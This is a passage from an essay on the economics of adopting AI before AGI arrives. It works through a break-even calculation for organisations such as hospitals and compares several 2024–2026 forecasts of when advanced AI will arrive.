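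If AI did speed up learning in this way, it would shorten an early adopter's lead. Suppose learning everything useful about running a certain kind of clinic takes ten years, and one clinic has been learning for five years when another starts. If AI then lets both learn five times as fast, the first clinic finishes after one year and the second after two, so the five-year lead shrinks to one year and then disappears. The lead would last longer if there were always more to learn.

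Beraja and Talamàs don't show that latecomers would overtake anyone, since in their model new businesses don't drive out old ones and every business gets the same technology. A latecomer may also have less for the AI to learn from. Some of the tools they describe search a company's emails, documents and logs for past decisions, and these tools work best in a company that has kept those records. A hospital also can't get experience of a flu season from software before that season happens.

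Beraja and Talamàs found almost no correlation across industries between the value of faster learning and the share of tasks that language models could speed up. Courier companies had the most to gain, with output rising by a factor of 3.4, but relatively few of their tasks suit today's language models. They would need vans, depots and perhaps robots as well as a model's advice.

### A break-even that depends on the date

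An organisation can lose money by preparing for AGI even if the preparation works, because AGI may come before it pays off. Suppose adoption costs 2 and returns 1 a year until AGI replaces the system. A share of the groundwork then keeps its value, because the organisation would otherwise have to pay for it at that point. Compared with doing nothing until AGI arrives, the organisation's gain is

gain = years until AGI + 2 × share kept − 2.

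| Share of the groundwork that keeps its value | AGI after 18 months | AGI after five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| A quarter | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Half | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| All | 1.5 | 5.0 |

If AGI arrives in 18 months, the organisation has to keep a quarter of the groundwork's value to break even. If it arrives in five years, adoption pays off well even if all the groundwork becomes useless. An organisation that expects to keep none of that value, and thinks AGI will arrive on one of these two dates, should still adopt unless it is more than about 86 per cent sure of the earlier date.

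Groundwork often produces nothing at first, as the J-curve predicts. If the first year brings no return, every figure in the table falls by 1. In that case, the organisation would have to keep three-quarters of the value for adoption to be worthwhile if AGI came after 18 months. If it would keep none of the value, it should adopt only if it put the chance of AGI arriving that early below about 57 per cent.

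Groundwork can also remain useful after AGI arrives but lose most of its value. Suppose all of it is still useful after 18 months, but AGI could do the same work for a tenth of the price. The organisation has then saved only 0.2 instead of 2, and is 0.3 worse off for having started. Permission to use patients' data is therefore a safer investment than a program that moves the data, because an AGI could write the program cheaply but the hospital would still have to ask for permission.

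The relevant date is when AGI replaces the system in that organisation, which could be long after AGI first works in a laboratory. If a model arrives in 18 months but a hospital needs two more years to get approval for it, today's system earns 3.5 and makes a profit even if none of the groundwork carries over. The dispute over diffusion therefore affects estimates of both the system's income and the groundwork's lasting value. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the old system runs for longer and more of the groundwork is needed afterwards. If Aschenbrenner is right, both the income and the lasting value could disappear at about the same time.

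The calculation compares only two options, adopting now and waiting for AGI. A firm that expects a much better model next year, though not AGI, may do best to run a pilot, as in Tewari's example.

### When AGI might arrive

The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They mean the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI.

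The main new evidence in Lifland and colleagues' forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues wrote the forecast quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought errors were very unlikely to change the conclusion.

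The group has changed its mind often. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying a Guardian article from January, reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s. In the same article, Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said people were beginning to see how much real-world inertia would delay full social change. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "Automated Coder", a system that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using to write code, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

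In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to estimate that date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Halstead still put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at only 60 per cent. Three months later he joined the others in expecting the more demanding milestone in 2027. A hospital that based its budget on these forecasts would have revised it several times in a year.

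The Forecasting Research Institute is at the other extreme. It surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, before METR published its estimate. The two groups differ partly because they are predicting different things.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI that can do basically all remote jobs | By the end of 2027 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | AI as able as Nobel Prize winners that can use a computer as people do | About an even chance within one to three years, 90 per cent within ten |
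| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 |

An AI that meets Anthropic's needs as a researcher could exist for years before any AI outperforms good professionals in every office job, so Lifland and colleagues could be right about 2027 and the institute's panel could also be right about its own question. The AI Futures Project defines AGI much more strictly, as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Since August, its forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That assumption would be false if governments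 and companies acted on Amodei's call to pace the frontier.

None of these definitions requires regulatory approval. If a Superhuman AI Researcher appears at the end of 2027 and useful products follow one to five years later, as Amodei's range for revenue suggests, a hospital deciding at the end of 2026 has two to six years before those products arrive. In the break-even example, a system that earns from the start has paid for itself by then even if none of the groundwork survives, but a ten-year records project that brings no benefit until it is finished would have earned nothing. The hospital could reduce that risk by dividing the project into stages that are each useful within two years, starting with a single allergy list that every department can read.
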